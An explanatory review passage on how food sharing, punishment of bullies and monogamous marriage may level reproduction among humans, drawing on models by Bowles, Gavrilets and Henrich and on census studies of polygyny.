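Animals that work equally and pool their food can still have unequal numbers of offspring. Poethke and Liebig (2008), in *Risk-sensitive foraging and the evolution of cooperative breeding and reproductive skew*, model animals that need a minimum amount of food to breed. Suppose the minimum is 10 units and each of two animals collects 8. If they split the food equally, neither can breed, but if one gets all 16 units, it can. Pooling may therefore go together with extreme reproductive skew, as it does in many insect colonies.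 An unrelated animal with a one in ten chance of becoming the breeder would gain by joining such a pair only if the pair's output per head were more than five times that of a solitary animal. A man who eats as well as his campmates but cannot find a wife is in a similar position to the nonbreeding animal.

Finally, sharing food cannot make up for some losses. In Bowles's model, which is driven by contests between groups, altruists may be the people willing to fight, and fighters risk their lives. If a man dies at twenty without children, a share of later kills cannot restore his fitness. Campmates might feed the children of an older man who died, but records of who ate whose food during a two-week trip do not measure this. The levy is more realistic for altruists who lose time or food, like the man who missed a day's hunting to drive off a leopard.

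Sharing probably reduces an altruist's losses, but the fraction of food given away is a poor estimate of how much. Bowles's alternative assumption, that leveling removes one third of those losses, is at least as defensible as his benchmark of two thirds.

### Why people share, and what each reason levels

Whether real sharing protects altruists as a levy does depends on why people share, and anthropologists have several competing explanations.

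As Gurven notes, researchers widely accept that pooling smooths out day-to-day differences in what people bring home. An Ache hunter had about a 40 percent chance of killing nothing on a given day. If seven such hunters pooled their meat and their luck was independent, all of them would fail on only about one day in 600. But pooling mainly insures people against bad luck, and luck tends to even out over a lifetime. A man who hunts less every week because he guards the camp has a permanently lower income, and the other members of a fair insurance scheme would eventually notice that he contributes less.

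People who share food out of reciprocity favor those likely to repay them. Gurven, Hill and Kaplan point out that, of the explanations they test, only reciprocity requires the exchange to balance. If it balances exactly, each family eats over time as much as it produced, so sharing does not level consumption or reduce the altruist's disadvantage.

Under tolerated theft, the owner of a large carcass gives in to hungry neighbors because he is already full and the remaining meat is not worth defending to him. Sharing continues until another mouthful is worth the same to everyone. What a person receives does not depend on what he has given, so this explanation of sharing is the closest to a levy.

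A hunter may also share to display his skill. In *Showing off* (1991), the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes tested whether men pursue food that wins them attention rather than food that best supports their families. If display brings a good hunter allies or mates, sharing evens out how much people eat but may widen differences in fitness.

People also give food to relatives. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a case study from Siberia, quotes a woman from the village of Ust Avam on a single mother related to her family: "we are not stingy when she asks for some." The mother does not hunt or fish, so she cannot easily repay them in kind, and the gift raises a poor household's income. But when sharing follows kinship, it levels differences within families more than differences between them. Relatives also tend to carry the same genes, so if a gene influences altruism, kin sharing will often move food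 from one altruist to another, which does little to close the gap with non-altruists.

| Reason for sharing | Who receives food | Does it level meals? | Does it level fitness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | People who had a bad day | Yes, from day to day | A little, mainly by preventing hunger |
| Reciprocity | People who give in return | Only in the short run | No, if exchange balances |
| Tolerated theft | Hungry people nearby | Yes | Yes, as far as food determines fitness |
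| Display | Anyone, including onlookers | Yes | Not if display wins mates or allies |
| Kinship | Relatives | Mostly among kin | Mostly among kin |

Several of these reasons probably operate at once, which makes them hard to separate. When many Ache hunters killed the same kind of animal on one day, each gave away a smaller share, as expected under either tolerated theft or reciprocity. Kaplan and colleagues found in 1985 that the sharing of meat and honey fitted both explanations. But some foragers produced more than others over the long term, which suggested that the exchange was not fully balanced. This matters for altruists, because a low producer benefits only to the extent that others do not insist on repayment.

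### Keeping the strong in line

Tolerated theft leads to sharing if the owner of the meat cannot easily drive the others away. A very strong man might be able to do so, or might take the meat that weaker men bring home. Bowles's models leave out this problem because they treat sharing as a convention that each member prefers to keep.

Some recent fieldwork supports the idea of a convention. Between 2010 and 2016, Kristopher Smith, Coren Apicella and colleagues asked people in 56 Hadza camps to play a game in which each could keep honey or contribute it to the group. Contributions differed a lot between camps but little within them. People who had moved were not consistently generous or selfish from year to year, and the best predictor of a person's contribution was how much their current campmates gave. This is what we would expect if newcomers adopt a local rule. It fits less well with the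 models, in which altruists and non-altruists stay the same wherever they go.

Unlike a convention, a rule against bullying needs enforcement, because a successful bully gains by breaking it. Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that the rank and file of a forager band enforce it by jointly dominating anyone who tries to rise above them. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in contrast to most ape groups, where a few individuals dominate the rest. He thinks that an African ape living 5 to 7 million years ago probably already formed coalitions against its alphas, and that by the late Paleolithic humans had an egalitarian political order like that of today's nomadic bands.

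Boehm's evidence comes from his 1993 survey of ethnographers' reports on several dozen small-scale societies. The reports describe sanctions ranging from teasing to killing. Richard Lee found that the !Kung disparage a hunter's fat kill as hardly worth carrying home, so that he will not become arrogant. Colin Turnbull described how Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Africa, secretly set his net in front of everyone else's to catch the first animals the beaters drove forward. The camp shamed and threatened him until he gave up his meat. People may also ignore a man who gives orders, move away without him or expel him.

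In the most serious cases, the group kills the offender. Lee recorded how a !Kung community ambushed and killed /Twi, a man who had killed several people. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that they all shared responsibility.

These reports show that foragers sometimes act together against individuals, but they are weaker evidence of how strongly such action levels reproduction. Cephu took more than his share, so punishing him resembled enforcing a levy. /Twi was killed for murder, which societies with kings and nobles also punish by execution. Bowles and his frequent coauthor Herbert Gintis observe that foragers generally reserve extreme physical harm for crimes like adultery and murder. Foragers also cannot fine a man who owns almost nothing or imprison him in a camp that is about to move. Most of the time, then, a camp has to rely on disapproval and the threat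 of exclusion.

### Why bystanders might help the weak

Coalitions against bullies raise a problem of their own. Someone who helps a weaker man keep his food risks injury, and the food still belongs to the other man. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, built a model in which natural selection can nevertheless favor helping. It works as follows:

1. Members of a group differ in strength. Each finds food one item at a time, 50 items in a simulated lifetime.
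2. Whenever someone finds an item, a groupmate challenges him for it. Either can fight or back down. If both fight, the stronger usually wins, and both pay a cost, with the loser paying more.
3. A third member watches and may join the finder against the challenger. The helper never receives any of the food. At best he loses nothing, because the challenger backs down.
4. Genes determine how strong a member must be, relative to his opponent, before he fights as a finder, as a challenger or as a helper. Members judge strength with some error.
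5. Members have offspring in proportion to their total food raised to a power β, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the simulations.

When there are no helpers and fights are harmful, weak finders evolve to give up their food without resistance. Fights are then rare, and the strong have far more offspring than the weak.

Helping can spread because members of a group compete with each other for a share of its next generation. Suppose three men have 10, 5 and 5 units of food and β is 2, so each amount is squared. Their food then counts as 100, 25 and 25, and each poorer man has 25/150, or 16.7 percent, of the group's offspring. If the rich man takes one unit from one of the poorer men, the amounts count as 121, 16 and 25. The third man still has his 5 units, but his share of the offspring falls to 25/162, or 15.4 percent. He would gain by preventing the theft if doing so used up less than about a fifth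 of a unit of his food. Gavrilets calls this incentive the egalitarian drive.

The incentive to help is small compared with the risks. In the simulations, the loser of a fight loses at least 2 units and the winner loses at least 0.2, so a helper gains mainly when the bully sees that he is outmatched and gives up. Helping therefore evolved only if two allies together were much stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. The model multiplies their average strength by 2 to the power α, and helping required an α of about 3, the highest value Gavrilets tried. Two equally strong partners then fight like one man eight times as strong as either of them. Under Frederick Lanchester's square law for battles between armies with guns, α would be 2 and the pair would be only four times as strong. Larger coalitions could make up the difference, since three partners would be nine times as strong under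 the same law, and Gavrilets expects multiple helpers to strengthen the effect.

Helping also evolved more easily in small groups, in groups where the strong had already monopolized reproduction, and where members could judge each other's strength accurately. It greatly reduced bullying but did not produce complete equality. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes an earlier model by Gavrilets and colleagues in which individuals became more or less inclined to help particular groupmates as they experienced conflicts, without weighing advantages and disadvantages. Under some conditions, the whole group shifted suddenly to full equality.

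The 2012 model is a partial answer to Boyd's question about where leveling came from. It does not require relatives, repayment, reputation or competition between groups, and Gavrilets intends it to describe instincts that evolved before language and culture. Such leveling could therefore have existed before altruism.

Two features limit what the model explains. First, its helpers protect possession. In the simulations, strong helping went together with greater respect for ownership, so a weak hunter could keep his antelope, whereas a levy takes most of it and divides it. Second, the model contains no demand for sharing, although the egalitarian drive could in principle also turn bystanders against a hunter who keeps too much.

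Second, the drive depends on β being more than 1, meaning that additional food is worth more to someone who already has plenty. Tolerated theft depends on the opposite, since a full man gives up meat because he has little use for it. If β were 1, the bystander in the example would have a quarter of the offspring with or without the theft. If it were less than 1, he would gain from the theft. A β above 1 suits competition for mates or rank, in which a small lead can bring most of the rewards, better than it suits daily meals.

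### Who pays for punishment

Teasing a boastful hunter involves almost no effort or risk, especially if everyone joins in, but expelling an armed man is dangerous. People who leave punishment to others still benefit from it, so punishers should become rarer for the same reason other altruists do.

Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, simulated a version of this problem in which the punishment is ostracism. The population lives in 20 groups of 20 people. Everyone in a group can work, which costs 0.1 units of fitness and produces 0.2, and the group divides its output equally. There are three types of people:

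- Reciprocators always work, and they pay 0.1 to ostracize a shirker whom they catch.
- Cooperators always work but never punish.
- Selfish people work only as much as the risk of ostracism makes worthwhile.

An ostracized person lives alone and loses 0.1 fitness per period until another group takes him in. All the simulations began with only selfish people, and the other types entered through mutation.

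Cooperation could become established in as few as 500 periods, or 125 generations. Over the long run, reciprocators averaged 37 percent of the population, cooperators 25 percent and selfish people 38 percent. People shirked only 11 percent of the time, because the selfish mostly worked in groups with enough reciprocators to discourage shirking.

Reciprocators persisted for two reasons. Where shirking is rare, they seldom have to punish anyone, so they do almost as well as cooperators. And groups in which cooperators replace them become vulnerable to selfish members. Bowles and Gintis trace one group that began in period 320 with about equal numbers of each type. By period 340, it consisted mostly of cooperators, with a few selfish members. With hardly anyone left to punish them, the selfish members shirked more and multiplied at the cooperators' expense. The group shrank, and in period 390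 it fell below the minimum of six members and broke up.

In terms of Price's equation, cooperators increase relative to reciprocators within groups, but selection between groups works against them because groups full of cooperators do badly. Bowles and Gintis stress that their model, unlike most related models, needs no group extinctions in war. It still relies on differences between groups, as some grow and send out migrants while others shrink.

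The result holds up fairly well when Bowles and Gintis change the assumptions. Reciprocators rarely became established in groups larger than about 120, but most forager bands are much smaller. Family ties help but are not essential. Relatedness within groups averaged about 10 percent, and when the simulation assigned all children to groups at random, shirking rose from 11 to 24 percent. How long shirking takes to fall is less certain. The benchmark mutation rate of one in a hundred is very high for a gene. With 20 groups and a rate below one in five hundred, shirking took an average of 30,000 periods to fall below 10 percent, or about 190,000 years at 25 years per generation. With 50 groups and a rate of one in five hundred, it took only about 1,500 periods, or 9,000 years.

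The simulation has a larger gap as an explanation of food sharing because its groups already divide all output equally. Its reciprocators punish people who do not work, so it explains how a group that shares everything can prevent laziness, but not why a successful hunter would agree to share in the first place. Everyone in it is also equally strong, so punishing a bully is no more dangerous than punishing anyone else. Gavrilets's model includes differences in strength but does not pool output. Neither model covers the case that worries a camp most, a strong and productive man who refuses to share.

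Groups can also accept some inequality in exchange for enforcement. Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) discuss the idea that people sometimes prefer to have a leader because rank can help settle disputes and prevent free riding. A leader who receives extra food for this work has a selfish reason to do it.

### How egalitarian foragers were

Boehm's argument and Bowles's benchmark both rely on mobile bands that share meat widely. But foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America, who lived largely on salmon, had nobles, commoners and slaves. According to *Dominance Styles and Variability of Social Relationships in Non-Human and Human Primates*, hierarchy varies more among human populations than among populations of any other primate. Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014), in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*, consider it unclear whether today's egalitarian mobile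 foragers are a good model for early human groups.

Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki made this case in 2022. They reviewed ethnographic and archaeological evidence from 34 regions and found many peoples without agriculture who were more settled, more numerous and less equal than in the standard picture. The archaeological evidence suggests that this variety goes back well into the Pleistocene. Farmers and states have also taken over much of the best land, so the foragers anthropologists have studied may not represent those who once lived along rich rivers and coasts.

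If early groups varied this much, the 2006 model is wrong to assume a single leveling rate. Levies varied in the 2003 simulation, which is probably closer to a world in which some camps divided every carcass and others had chiefs. They averaged only about a fifth when sharing was the only rule. With an average that low, the protection of altruists would depend more on contests between groups and on other kinds of leveling.

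## Monogamous marriage as reproductive leveling

Marriage rules are another kind of leveling, and they act directly on reproduction. Alexander suggested that monogamy helps hold large nations together. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) developed this idea into a detailed argument about competition between societies.

About 85 percent of the societies that anthropologists have recorded allow polygyny, in which a man may have more than one wife. The usual explanation, the polygyny threshold model, is that a woman may do better as the second wife of a man with 30 hectares than as the only wife of a man with 10. Polygyny should then increase as wealth becomes more unequal. But *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* describes a "polygyny paradox", in which polygyny became rarer as people moved from farming plentiful land to farming scarce land, although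 wealth became more unequal. Today most rich countries enforce monogamy by law. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963.

Some societies are monogamous without a law requiring it, because they are poor and no man has enough to attract a second wife. The puzzle is why societies like ancient Greece and Rome had a norm that held even rich men to one wife, when rich men had the most to lose from this norm and often the most influence over it.

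Henrich and colleagues propose that monogamy spread because it made societies safer and more productive, so that they outcompeted others or were copied by them. In their argument, the marriage rule benefits the group directly, and altruists play no special part. The sharing rule in the 2003 simulation burdens the group and benefits it only by protecting altruists.

### Twenty men and twenty women

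Henrich and colleagues illustrate the effect of polygyny with 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry one woman. The top five then marry a second, the top two a third and the top man a fourth. All the women are then married, but eight men (40 percent) are not. Polygyny can therefore leave many men single even when most husbands, here seven of 12, have only one wife.

Suppose each wife raises four children. The table compares monogamy with a levy of one half on children, as if a group could pool them like meat.

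| Men, by status | Wives under polygyny | Children under polygyny | Children after a levy of one half | Children under monogamy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 2nd | 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3rd to 5th | 2 each | 8 each | 6 each | 4 each |
| 6th to 12th | 1 each | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| 13th to 20th | 0 | 0 | 2 each | 4 each |

Levies in real societies fall on food or wealth, and they do not change who is richer than whom. If parents give their daughters to the richest suitor, a non-altruist still marries before a slightly poorer altruist, so the levy does not improve the altruist's chances of marrying. Limiting each man to one wife does improve them, even when only wealth rank matters.

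Under polygyny, a man who slips from eighth to ninth in the ranking keeps his one wife, but a man who slips from twelfth to thirteenth loses his only chance to marry. Under monogamy, neither loses a wife. In this example, monogamy sets the leveling rate t at 1 for wives and 0 for everything else.

### From fewer bachelors to stronger groups

Henrich and colleagues measure competition among men by dividing the variance in men's number of children by the square of the average, then dividing the result by the same figure for women. If all couples stayed together for life and had children only with each other, this ratio would be 1. Among Mormons, it fell from 2.4 in 1830 to 1.17 by the late nineteenth century, after the U.S. government had suppressed plural marriage. Henrich and colleagues describe this as a more than eightfold drop, but the ratio itself roughly halved, and only its excess above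 1 fell that much. They concede that much else changed in those decades, but other societies show a similar contrast, with a ratio of 2.47 among the polygynous Dogon of Mali and 1.25 among contemporary Americans.

The argument also extends to crime, because a man with little prospect of marrying has less to lose by taking risks. Unmarried men do commit more crime, but men who are unlikely to offend may also be more likely to marry. To address this, Robert Sampson and colleagues followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70 and compared each man's married and unmarried years. The men were 35 percent less likely to commit a crime when married, and half as likely to commit a property or violent crime. A study of Nebraska prisoners found a similar effect for marriage but none for living with a girlfriend. Men may marry when they are already settling down, so even these comparisons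 could overstate the effect.

Henrich and colleagues also used data from 157 countries to test whether polygyny leaves more men single. The pool of unmarried men was 13 to 27 percent larger where polygyny was widespread than where it was negligible, and countries with more unmarried men had more murder, rape, theft and fraud. They warn against placing much confidence in these results, because the measure of polygyny is crude and the data on inequality are incomplete.

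Better evidence comes from places where men outnumber women because parents prefer sons. Chinese provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times, for reasons unrelated to crime, so economists could use the timing to estimate how the sex ratio affects crime. They estimated that each increase of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women raised property and violent crime by about 3 percent. The ratio rose from 1.053 to 1.095 between 1988 and 2004, which would account for an increase in crime of about 13 percent, while crime nearly doubled. A surplus of men therefore seems to cause crime, but it explains only a small part of the rise. These estimates do not test whether polygyny creates such a surplus.

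Monogamy might also lead rich men to invest in their children instead of seeking more wives. Henrich and colleagues have no direct evidence of this, so they look at children's survival. In 22 sub-Saharan countries, children in polygynous families were 24 percent more likely to die than children in monogamous ones. Among nineteenth-century Mormons, poor men's wives raised an average of 6.9 children each to age 15 and rich men's wives 5.5, although the poor men had less than a tenth of the rich men's wealth.

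Child mortality in 1980 was higher in highly polygynous countries than in monogamous ones, but much of the gap may come from other conditions in Africa. The rate was 19.4 percent in 28 highly polygynous countries, nearly all African, and 11.6 percent in 58 monogamous countries at similar latitudes. In 20 African countries with less polygyny, it was 18.3 percent.

The economist Michèle Tertilt used a model to estimate the effect of monogamy on national income. Men in the model can spend their wealth on additional wives and receive payments when their daughters marry. Tertilt fitted the model to highly polygynous countries. When she then imposed monogamy, men had fewer children, saved more and invested in production, and income per person rose substantially. Allowing polygyny but letting women make the reproductive decisions had a much smaller effect.

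Henrich and colleagues have the least evidence for the final step of their argument, that these benefits helped monogamous societies prevail. Legal bans on polygyny came as countries tried to emulate the West, which suggests that monogamy spread more by imitation than by conquest. Christianity may have helped by giving monogamous marriage divine sanction, which even kings needed to produce legitimate heirs. They limit the argument to very complex societies with extensive trade, standing armies and skilled occupations.

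They think polygyny may be an advantage for groups that live by raiding, because men without wives have a strong motive to raid. This complicates the comparison with Bowles's models, in which leveling helps groups win contests by preserving altruists. A small group in which every man had a wife might keep more altruists but have fewer men eager to fight.

### How unequal human reproduction is

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross et al., 2023) uses data from 90 human societies and 49 mammal species. Ross and colleagues found that the sex difference in reproductive inequality is smaller in humans than in most other mammals, although it falls within the mammalian range. They attribute the smaller difference to institutions that support monogamy, to the limited extent of polygyny where it exists, and especially to children's dependence on care from both parents.

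If children need their father's care, a man with three families can give less to each, so each additional wife adds fewer surviving children. The Mormon figures fit this pattern. Reproduction among men would then be fairly equal even without a monogamy rule, so such a rule would reduce inequality less.

Most marriages in polygynous societies are monogamous, according to the review *Are We Monogamous* (2019). Among the Savanna Pumé, hunter-gatherers in South America, 11 percent of men and 20 percent of women are in a polygynous marriage at some point in their lives. Men are on average about 15 percent heavier than women, whereas male gorillas weigh nearly twice as much as females. Large size differences usually evolve where males fight for control of many females. Marriage is also a reasonable guide to who fathers children, since median estimates of mistaken paternity are between 1.7 and 3.3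 percent.

The species average covers large differences between cultures. *The multinomial index*, a paper on measuring reproductive skew, notes that reproductive inequality varies especially with marriage systems and wealth inequality. Marriage rules may therefore matter most in wealthy, unequal societies, where rich men could otherwise support many wives.

### Where the additional wives come from

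In the example of 20 men and 20 women, every additional wife for one man leaves another man single. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025) showed in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* how much this depends on equal numbers of men and women looking for spouses. If 28 women were available, the top five men could still have 13 wives between them and the other 15 men could have one each.

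Several things can produce such a surplus of women. Women usually live longer than men. Where men marry younger women, more of the men have died before reaching the usual age for men to marry. If the population is growing, the younger women also come from larger generations. At 2 percent growth a year, the generation born ten years later is 22 percent larger.

Gaddy and colleagues built a demographic model to calculate how much polygyny a population can sustain without leaving any man single. It assumes no migration, 105 boys born for every 100 girls, and an average of 2.5 wives per polygynous man. If there are A available women per man, a share x of men are polygynous, and every other man has one wife, then 2.5x + (1 − x) = A, so x = (A − 1)/1.5.

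| Conditions | Women per man (A) | Share of men who can have 2.5 wives (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25; no growth; spouses the same age; life expectancy 45 for men and 50 for women | 1.01 | 0.7% |
| Men aged 45; 2% growth; wives ten years younger; life expectancy 66 for both sexes | 1.18 | 12.1% |
| Men aged 45; 2% growth; wives ten years younger; life expectancy 30 for men and 38 for women | 1.78 | 52.3% |

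With the five polygynous men in the 2012 example, there would have to be at least 1.4 women per man for every man to marry. Under the conditions in the second row, about 22 percent of men would be left single, compared with 40 percent when the sexes are equal in number. Under the conditions in the third row, every man could marry.

Gaddy and colleagues then tested the assumption against 84.1 million individual records from 74 censuses, taken between 1969 and 2016 in 30 countries in Africa, Asia and Oceania. They divided the countries into 11,943 localities and asked, within each census, whether localities where more married men were polygynous also had more men in their twenties who had never married. The association was significantly positive in only 6 censuses, significantly negative in 34, and not significant in the other 34.

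The result hardly depended on the method of analysis. Across 116,424 combinations of definitions, age ranges and statistical tests, negative associations outnumbered positive ones in all but 28. No combination gave a significant positive association in more than 18 percent of the censuses. In each country's latest census, the association was positive in two countries, Mozambique and South Africa, and negative in 15.

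A surplus of women does not fully explain the negative association, most of which remained when Gaddy and colleagues took local sex ratios into account. They suggest that communities with more polygyny also place a higher value on marriage and children, which encourages men to marry and outweighs any shortage of wives. This may be partly a rural-urban difference, since polygyny is more common in rural Africa and city life tends to weaken the pressure to marry. They say both ideas still need testing.

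The same study also used 26 million records from the 1880 U.S. census. In 24 counties with Mormon polygyny, a smaller share of men in their twenties had never married than in the rest of the West, the Midwest or the Northeast. Only the South had a smaller share. The comparison with the rest of the West favors the Mormon counties because much of that region had few women. But 19 of the 24 also had a smaller share of unmarried men than the average for other counties with a similar sex ratio.

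This weakens a calculation in the 2012 paper. From a sample of 90 Mormon husbands with 183 wives, Henrich and colleagues inferred that about 93 other men must have had no wife. The inference assumes that there were as many men as women and that everyone was looking for a spouse.

### Whether polygyny delays marriage

Many of the unmarried men who concern Henrich and colleagues are young, and a man who marries at 35 may spend his twenties much like a man who never marries. In *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, Deng (2026) reanalyzed the census data with a different measure of polygyny, the number of married women per married man. Unlike the share of men who are polygynous, this number rises when a man with two wives marries a third. It also counts wives who live in separate dwellings, whom a census may not connect to their husband. But it can rise for other reasons, such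 as when husbands leave home to find work.

Deng found that most of the associations between polygyny and unmarried men in their twenties were positive, and that adjusting for education, population density and sex ratio strengthened them. In the combined censuses, the association was strongest at ages 20 to 24 and almost absent at ages 40 to 49. In this analysis, polygyny delays men's marriage but does not produce lifelong bachelors.

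In *Reply to Deng*, Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2026) object to two of the adjustments. Polygyny may cause young men to leave an area, so adjusting for the sex ratio would remove part of polygyny's effect. Polygyny and bachelorhood may both affect education, in which case adjusting for education can create a misleading association between them. They add that averaging over many countries hides differences that depend on local demography.

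The letters also conflict on the unadjusted figures. Gaddy and colleagues say Deng's measure simply reproduces the unadjusted results behind their own argument, which is hard to reconcile with Deng's report of mostly positive associations.

The demographic model nevertheless suggests some delay in men's marriage. In the model, there are enough wives for everyone partly because men marry women ten years younger, and men who do so usually marry later than women. Henrich and colleagues had themselves reported a wider age gap in highly polygynous countries, 6.4 years between husbands and their first wives, compared with 2.8 in similar monogamous countries.

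Gaddy and colleagues doubt that the delay in marriage leads to violence. They see no obvious reason for men to join an armed group in the meantime if the custom is to marry between 25 and 30, which is earlier than in the West. This is a reasonable objection to the strongest claims about polygyny and war, but the delay could still affect crime.

### Which links still hold

The census results mainly undermine the assumption that polygyny generally leaves many men without wives. They do not show what would happen if the same communities banned polygyny. A community that values marriage highly might have even fewer single men under monogamy. But competition between societies acts on all their customs together, so if polygynous societies do not have more unmarried men, they do not have the disadvantage that the 2012 argument attributes to them.

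The assumption may still hold in some populations. Without population growth, the ratio in the second row of the table would be only 0.97 women per man, so any polygyny would leave some men single. The ratio in the third row would still be 1.46, because mortality there is so high. Polygyny is therefore most likely to leave men without wives where mortality is low and the population grows slowly, as in many of the rich countries that now enforce monogamy. Most of the census evidence comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where conditions are closer to those that sustain polygyny.

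The evidence that marriage reduces individual men's crime still holds, as does the evidence from China that a surplus of men increases crime. Neither shows how much crime polygyny causes, and if polygyny mainly delays men's marriage rather than preventing it, the effect is probably smaller than Henrich and colleagues supposed.

Their arguments about investment in children and saving do not depend on unmarried men, because a rich man can spend his wealth on a second wife whether or not poorer men are able to marry. These arguments have other weaknesses. Gaddy and colleagues cite recent studies in which other differences between families largely explain the association between polygyny and poor health in children, and Tertilt's results come from a model.

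Monogamy would still level reproduction with 28 women for 20 men, but it would remove less inequality than with 20 women. Under polygyny, the variance in the number of wives divided by the square of the average is 0.33 with 28 women, compared with 1.2 with 20. In both cases some men have four times as many wives as others, but with 28 women every man has at least one. An altruist who loses status under polygyny might then lose a second wife but not his only one.

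### Inheritance and infection

*Evolution of monogamous marriage by maximization of inclusive fitness* (Fortunato and Archetti, 2009) offers a possible explanation for the spread of monogamy that is based on families rather than unmarried men. Its model treats marriage as the outcome of how men and women each allocate resources to the next generation. Under two conditions, having one wife can be better even for a rich man. Fortunato also co-wrote the 2025 census study.

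The first condition is that an estate loses value when a family divides it. Suppose a man has 20 hectares and each wife has two sons. With one wife, each son inherits 10 hectares, and if a 10-hectare farm can support four children, the man has eight grandchildren. With two wives, four sons inherit 5 hectares each. If a 5-hectare farm can support only one child, he has four grandchildren and would do better with one wife.

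The second condition concerns paternity. A wife may be more faithful if her husband reserves his property for her children. Suppose that a second wife would increase his grandchildren from eight to ten but lower the probability that each of his wives' children is his from 95 to 75 percent. He would then expect 7.5 biological grandchildren instead of 7.6.

Fortunato and Archetti link monogamous marriage to the spread of intensive farming in Eurasia, where land became scarce and essential to raising a family. They argue that this explanation fits the historical evidence better than one based on cooperation within groups. Pacific Standard's *Monogamy, Polygyny and the Well-Tended Garden* quotes their point that monogamy "long predates the establishment of large nation states." This counts against an explanation based on modern nations, but less against that of Henrich and colleagues, who trace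 the norm to Greece and Rome.

A more serious problem is that the model explains why a man might choose one wife, but not why his neighbors would punish him for having two. Henrich and colleagues make this objection to all explanations based only on individual choice. They add that governments still struggle to suppress polygynous communities and that wealthy North Americans seldom have several wives, though their wealth rarely consists of farmland.

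Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, explain the punishment through sexually transmitted infections. A man with three wives can pass an infection from one to the other two, whereas an infection in a faithful couple can spread only to the spouse. In their simulation, small groups cannot sustain these infections, and polygyny dominates. In larger groups the infections persist, especially in polygynous networks, and reduce fertility. People who punish polygynists lose some fitness by doing so, but they also reduce their own exposure to infection and so gain part of the benefit themselves.

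In the simulation, groups that punish polygynists also outcompete polygynous groups. This is still cultural group selection, but the group's advantage comes from fertility and does not require a large number of unmarried men. The simulation shows that monogamy can spread this way, which could explain why it became more common as settlements grew. It cannot show that infections in early farming societies were common or harmful enough for this to happen.

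The University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies* describes a 2026 study by Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda that directly compared the inheritance and group explanations across nearly 200 societies. They used statistical methods that account for shared ancestry, since related societies may have inherited the same marriage customs. Monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of farmland and with conditions that make land scarce. The evidence that monogamy reduced violence or increased cooperation was weak and inconsistent.

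The association between monogamy and landownership favors inheritance as the main reason monogamy arose, but it does not rule out a different reason for its later spread. Families might have adopted monogamy to protect their land, and countries might later have copied it from richer neighbors.

If inheritance was the main reason for monogamous marriage, the leveling of men's reproduction was a side effect, and it may have been incomplete because some men can remain unmarried even under monogamy. Keeping a farm whole can leave younger sons with no land and little chance of marrying. Henrich and colleagues note that many adults in nineteenth-century Europe never married and that very few children were born outside marriage. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* reports that lifelong celibacy in Buddhist and Christian societies is associated with competition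 over inherited wealth. A son who enters a monastery has no legitimate heirs to claim part of the estate.

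## When equal sharing weakens a group

Bowles's models assume that sharing reduces payoffs only slightly. In the 2003 simulation, pooling half of all payoffs reduces each member's payoff by 0.125 units out of about 10, a deduction meant to account for the weaker incentive to work. The true loss could be much larger, and members could cut back on the effort that decides whether a group wins its contests.

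### What a worker keeps

Suppose a hunter in a camp of 20 can bring home one more kilogram of meat by staying out longer. If the camp pools a fraction t of everything, he keeps 1 − t of the kilogram directly and gets back a twentieth of what goes into the pot. In a group of n people, his reward for an extra unit is:

(1 − t) + t/n

His family eats 525 grams of the extra kilogram if half is pooled, but 50 grams if everything is pooled, although he did all the walking.

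How much less he hunts depends on how quickly hunting becomes a burden. Economists often assume that the burden rises with the square of effort, so each additional hour is harder than the one before. Under that assumption, if a hunter cares only about his own family's food and keeps a fraction of his catch, his output falls to that fraction of what it would be without sharing. The last column of the table shows the food minus the burden of effort, compared with a camp that pools nothing.

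| Levy (t) in a camp of 20 | Fraction of an extra unit the worker keeps, and output compared with no pooling | Food minus the cost of effort, compared with no pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 96% |
| One third | 68% | 90% |
| One half | 53% | 77% |
| Two thirds | 37% | 60% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

Here, pooling half of its food reduces a camp's net output by 23 percent, about 18 times the loss in the 2003 simulation. Universal altruism raises output by only 10 percent in that simulation, so a camp of altruists that pooled half of its food would be poorer than a camp of non-altruists that pooled nothing.

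Real foragers do not cut back this much. Ache hunters gave away nearly nine tenths of their meat on forest trips and still hunted. A man may hunt to feed relatives in other families, to win respect or to avoid his campmates' contempt. He may also have to work longer to feed his children if he keeps less of each kill. The table shows what would happen if his only motive were to feed his own household.

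### Leaders who do the fighting

Gavrilets and Fortunato study the same problem in conflict between groups. In their model, many groups of equal size compete for a resource such as territory. Each member can work for the group, but doing so lowers his own fertility. The larger a group's share of the total effort, the more of the resource it gets and the more likely it is to leave descendant groups. Each member's rank determines what fraction of the group's winnings he receives. Members get their ranks by chance in every generation, and genes determine how much effort a member makes at each rank. Nobody punishes shirkers, and in the basic version groupmates are unrelated.

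If all members receive equal fractions, each group's total effort evolves to (1 + q)/c regardless of group size, where q is the amount of the resource per person and c is the fertility lost per unit of effort. With q and c both equal to 1, a pair makes 2 units of effort in total, and so does a group of 20, whose members contribute a tenth of a unit each.

Unequal shares change who makes the effort. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for groups of two, again with q and c equal to 1.

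| Dominant member's share of the winnings | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Group's total effort | Dominant's share of the pair's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 | 27% |
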